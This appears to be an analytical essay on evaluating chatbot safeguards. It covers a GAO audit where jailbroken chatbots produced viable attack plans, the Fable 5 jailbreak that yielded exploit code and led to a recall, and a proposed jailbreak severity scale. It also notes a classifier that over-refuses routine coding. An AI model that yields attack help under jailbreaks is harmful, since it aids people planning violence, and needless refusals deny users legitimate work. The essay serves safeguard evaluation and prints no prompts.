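| The same exploits six months later | 75 | 80 | 50 | 5 |

The restriction on explaining Log4Shell withholds only one point, even though it looks the strictest because red-teamers got very little past it. The safeguard on exploits performs identically at both dates, but it withholds 25 points less at the second because other models have caught up. An outside tester usually can't get access to the unguarded model, but can still measure g (the score with the guarded model) and b (the score with what is already available). If g is higher, the difference is the uplift that gets past the safeguards.

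A restriction may still be vulnerable even if every attack in a test fails. If 30 red-teamers work separately and each has a 10% chance of success, all of them will fail about 4% of the time (0.9^30). A test of this size with no successes is therefore strong evidence against success rates much above 10%, but weak evidence against lower ones. Measuring false refusals takes far larger samples. At a rate of 0.05%, 2,000 ordinary exchanges contain one false refusal on average, so an operator would have to check tens of thousands to tell whether an update had raised the rate.

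The travel company should judge the restriction by its best red-teamer's result rather than the average, because a single leak is enough to make its discount rules public.

### Four chatbots, two scenarios

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI systems. In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) explains that the investigators picked these four using surveys and web-traffic data. They then randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario involving a mass-casualty attack with explosives, and the other two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

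GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports that all four chatbots tested produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The investigators triggered safeguards on every chatbot, including refusals, deleted information and suspended accounts, but got around them with what GAO calls common techniques. GAO withholds the prompts and doesn't reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

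Unlike many jailbreak tests, this one checked the quality of the answers. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who led the work, told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had read the instructions and confirmed that the device would detonate (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*). Other experts thought the grid attacks would have an effect. The plans had some errors, such as inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and the wrong date for an event. GAO still judged them "largely viable", though it did not test every instruction and changed some of its checks for safety.

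The audit's one success per product is enough to show that a persistent person could get such plans from all four, but not how often they would succeed. GAO ran one test per chatbot, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). A chatbot that produced a plan in one out of five such attempts would have had a 20% chance of failing its single test. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the chatbots.

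Researchers at CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, came closer to measuring how often chatbots give prohibited help. They posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots for help with violent attacks. Eight of the ten assisted in more than half of their responses, according to GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. This test is more informative about an impulsive teenager than GAO's, which is more relevant to an adult with a plan and a free day. An operator needs both kinds of test because a safeguard can stop one of these people and not the other.

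### The companies' objections

Anthropic's main complaint was that GAO had no baseline, so it could not measure uplift. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison with ordinary internet searches would be useful, but told the company that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope, IBTimes UK reports. The omission matters because GAO wrote in its own summary that the information "wasn't new" and that the chatbots' contribution was to turn it into plans within hours "rather than weeks or months". The audit measured the hours, but the weeks and months are presumably an estimate, and the claim that AI made the difference depends on that estimate.

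GAO could have tested this without a large trial. Ten investigators could each have spent 12 hours planning with a chatbot, and ten others the same time with only a search engine. The same experts could then have judged all twenty plans without knowing who used which tool. This would have taken 240 hours, or six working weeks for one person, plus the experts' time. With groups this small, only a large difference would be convincing, such as nine viable plans against three, but a change from months to hours ought to produce one.

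OpenAI objected that GAO hadn't consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. The investigators did assemble the plans themselves, drawing on other sources and their own experience. GAO replied that it had described its methods and repeated that ChatGPT had eventually provided usable information. That reply addresses whether ChatGPT helped, but not how much. A tester can determine this by labelling each element of a finished plan with its source, then asking an expert which elements a novice would have struggled to supply.

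The company also reviewed 325 of the responses and told GAO that three fell short of its policies. If those three are among the 325, fewer than 1% broke OpenAI's rules, and the investigators still got the information they wanted. Walsh described similar figures from a discussion with one of the companies, which said that about a third of the responses to more than 300 prompts were benign answers, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. He replied that "those safeguards didn't work", since GAO had obtained the information anyway. Walsh is right to judge the safeguards by the whole attempt, because that is what matters with a determined user. If nearly all the responses were within OpenAI's rules, then much of the plan must have come from permitted answers or from the investigators, and stricter enforcement of the same rules would have removed only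 part of it.

All four companies said that they had improved their safeguards since the tests, which were at least several months old when GAO published the results. A spokesperson for OpenAI made the same point to ABC News, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI had also replayed the requests on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. GAO didn't verify that result. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that Astra resists people like the investigators, who chose each prompt after seeing the previous reply and would have chosen different prompts against Astra. To show that, OpenAI would have to let them try again.

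SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, pointed out that GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company moderates differently because they carry less risk than free or foreign ones. Some other users would probably have met stricter safeguards. But a person planning an attack can also buy a subscription, so testers should use the most trusted kind of account that an attacker could easily get.

Anthropic asked for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes the company's letter, which says Anthropic could use the detail to strengthen its safeguards. GAO has good reasons to keep the prompts out of a public document, but those reasons don't apply to giving each company its own transcripts in confidence. A company that learns only that its safeguards failed can't fix the problem or check that an update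 has fixed it.

The audit also tested, more or less by accident, whether the companies would notice. One suspended an account too late to interrupt the testing. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, which does very little to stop a user who has already read the answers. GAO couldn't tell whether those removals were safety measures or faults.

### Fable 5, from release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the month before, it doubled the number of people working on the model's safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The US government, AISI and several private organisations helped it red-team the safeguards for thousands of hours, and by the release nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at the time that narrow jailbreaks existed and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

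Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everybody that evening.

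Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objects that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It says the company had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the directive. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, but argues that a narrow jailbreak is no reason to recall a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It says that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases. That prediction follows if every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, which is Anthropic's view and fits the test results from other companies' models.

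The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict foreign access to advanced models. It advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that weeks of negotiation had produced "significant progress". He also said Anthropic was committed to working with the government on standards for assessing the security of AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that CAISI, part of Lutnick's department, reviewed the new safeguards before the government lifted the controls. The controls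 ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

Nearly all the public detail comes from Anthropic. Amazon doesn't appear to have published its researchers' report, and the government doesn't appear to have published any technical reasons. The government's decision is easier to understand given what it could have known on 12 June. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. A jailbreak that reached those abilities would have been serious, and officials may not have wanted to wait for Anthropic's analysis of whether this one did. Lutnick's letter also suggests that they wanted Anthropic to do more than fix one gap.

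### What the repair withheld

Anthropic's defence depends on a baseline test, which GAO's audit lacked. Anthropic gave weaker models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration of the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest and one of the oldest. On this evidence, the jailbreak provided no uplift.

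It did get past a rule, because Fable 5 is supposed to block exploit development. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only the discovery of a few minor flaws that were already known. Its 30 June account also mentioned the exploit code, but still described the whole episode as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Amazon's researchers had therefore found a real failure of the safeguard, although the information it failed to withhold was freely available.

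Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and lets through only answers too vague to help an attacker. The vagueness of those answers matters more than the block rate, because a determined user can try a hundred times. The 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported. Like OpenAI's replay, it doesn't show whether the same researchers could find another way in.

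When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, and Anthropic said on 12 June that other public models found the flaws without any jailbreak. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, a user who tries Amazon's technique today may get the answer from the older model. RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 also takes over some routine coding and debugging, where the new classifier wrongly refuses more requests. Programmers therefore lose some of the help they pay for, and it is hard to identify anyone the change prevents from getting an exploit.

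The classifier looks like a poor response to the jailbreak, though it may have been worthwhile for Anthropic as a way to end the suspension. According to Anthropic, CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. An operator can do better by first reproducing the reported attack, then running the same tasks on weaker models, and only then choosing whether to leave the gap, narrow it or withdraw the model. The comparison doesn't have to take long, since Anthropic had made a first version of it by the evening of the directive. A government can't be expected to rely on a company's word in those circumstances, but CAISI could have run the same tasks on public models over the weekend.

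### Four scores and five levels

After the recall, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so that companies and governments could agree on which ones deserve an urgent response. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) has five levels, numbered 0 to 4: none, low, medium, high and critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes.

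| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | Output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

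Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using AI models. A jailbreak that produces excellent exploits but works only for someone who has spent years manipulating chatbots would score high on gain and low on ease. Gain is lower if a jailbreak produces many outputs and only an expert can tell which of them work, because the user still needs the expertise to judge them.

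The four scores add up to a provisional level, which graders can raise but never lower. Anthropic says they can raise it if a single output is very dangerous, if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another one that is still open. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is at level 0.

On this scale, publishing a jailbreak raises its discoverability score to the maximum, while reporting it privately keeps the score at zero and gives the developer time to fix the weakness. Anthropic has opened a programme for such reports on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and is setting up a team to monitor its reporting channels around the clock. It promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures against the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

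### Log4Shell then and now

The shortcut makes the level in Anthropic's Log4Shell example fall from serious in December 2021 to zero today. Suppose graders in 2021 gave the jailbreak these invented scores: 4 for capability gain, 3 for ease and 1 for discoverability. If it worked only on Log4Shell, it would get 0 for breadth, for a total of 8. Graders could then raise the level because that one output was so dangerous.

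The capability gain is currently 0, so the graders stop there and don't need to assess whether the technique is easy to use or widely known.

How soon a jailbreak loses value depends on what it produces. The gain from finding Log4Shell disappeared once the flaw was public. A jailbreak that produced a working exploit would have kept some of its value until working exploits were also public, and for some people until those exploits were easy to use. Graders should therefore report with each score the output it refers to, the tools they compared that output with, and the date of the comparison.

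Based on Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak that led to the recall of Fable 5 would be at level 0. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it doesn't apply to GAO's findings, but the scale's four questions still help interpret them. GAO described its techniques as common, so discoverability would be high, and its investigators needed less than 12 hours, so the attacks were at least fairly easy. Each chatbot faced only one scenario, which provides little evidence about breadth. Capability gain is unknown because nobody measured the baseline. Since a zero for capability gain would end the scoring, a legislator can't determine from the audit whether any of the four results was an emergency.

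The shortcut would also work for the travel company's discount rules once they have leaked. It would work badly for profiles of private people, because a profile can do harm even when every record in it is public. An operator that adapts the scale to personal information should count saved time as a gain and give a score of zero only when the assembled profile is already easy to find.

### Graders with an interest in the result

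A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has an incentive to grade them low. Anthropic ran the comparison that cleared Fable 5 while the government was keeping the product off the market. Most of the companies drafting the scale with Anthropic also develop or sell AI models. The rule against lowering a provisional level limits this bias, but only for jailbreaks that get past the first axis. A grader with a generous view of what "widely available" tools can do could dismiss a finding by giving it a single zero on that axis.

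This bias is easier to check than most because anyone can buy access to the weaker models in the comparison. An outsider with the prompts and the code can repeat the test in an afternoon. Publishing the prompts would make the jailbreak more dangerous, so the outsiders best placed to do this are CAISI, AISI or the people who found the jailbreak. The finders have no reason to play it down, but they may have a reason to exaggerate it, particularly if they work for a competitor or sell security products. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. In its account of the recall, Anthropic says that CAISI tested the safeguards, but doesn't mention CAISI repeating the comparison with weaker models, which mattered most to the argument.

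The baseline includes other companies' models, which creates a harder problem. If a rival releases a model that writes exploits for anyone, every similar jailbreak of Fable 5 immediately becomes less severe. This is correct for a single finding, since fixing Fable 5 would no longer keep the exploit from anyone. But it also means that one company's carelessness lowers the standard the scale sets for all the others. Clauses about rival releases in some safety policies have a similar effect.

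The scoring can become circular, as can the belief that others will answer anyway. Suppose two companies' chatbots are the only sources of an exploit, and each provides it only when jailbroken. Each company scores its own jailbreak at zero because the other chatbot can produce the exploit, so neither company fixes its chatbot.

A rule about what belongs in the baseline would prevent this. Graders could count what other models disclose without a jailbreak, what is already published, and what open-weight models can do with their safeguards removed, since nobody can recall released weights. They would leave out anything a closed rival model discloses only when jailbroken. Anthropic's comparison seems to meet this standard for finding the flaws, which other models did without a bypass. Anthropic is less explicit about the exploit demonstration, saying only that every model "could produce" it.

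Another weakness is that the draft defines capability gain mainly by what helps experts. Suppose a free tool already carries out some attack but takes a week to learn, and a jailbroken chatbot carries it out for anyone who asks. An expert gains nothing, so a strict grader might give zero and stop before considering how easy the jailbreak is to use. But many more people could still become able to carry out the attack. Graders can avoid this by scoring the gain separately for a novice and an expert and using the higher score.

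A score of zero can also become outdated. Graders may dismiss a jailbreak because a competitor's closed model answered the same question freely in June. If that model refuses in September, the jailbreak may then be the easiest remaining way to get the answer. Whoever records a zero should list the models that justified it and review the finding when one of them changes.
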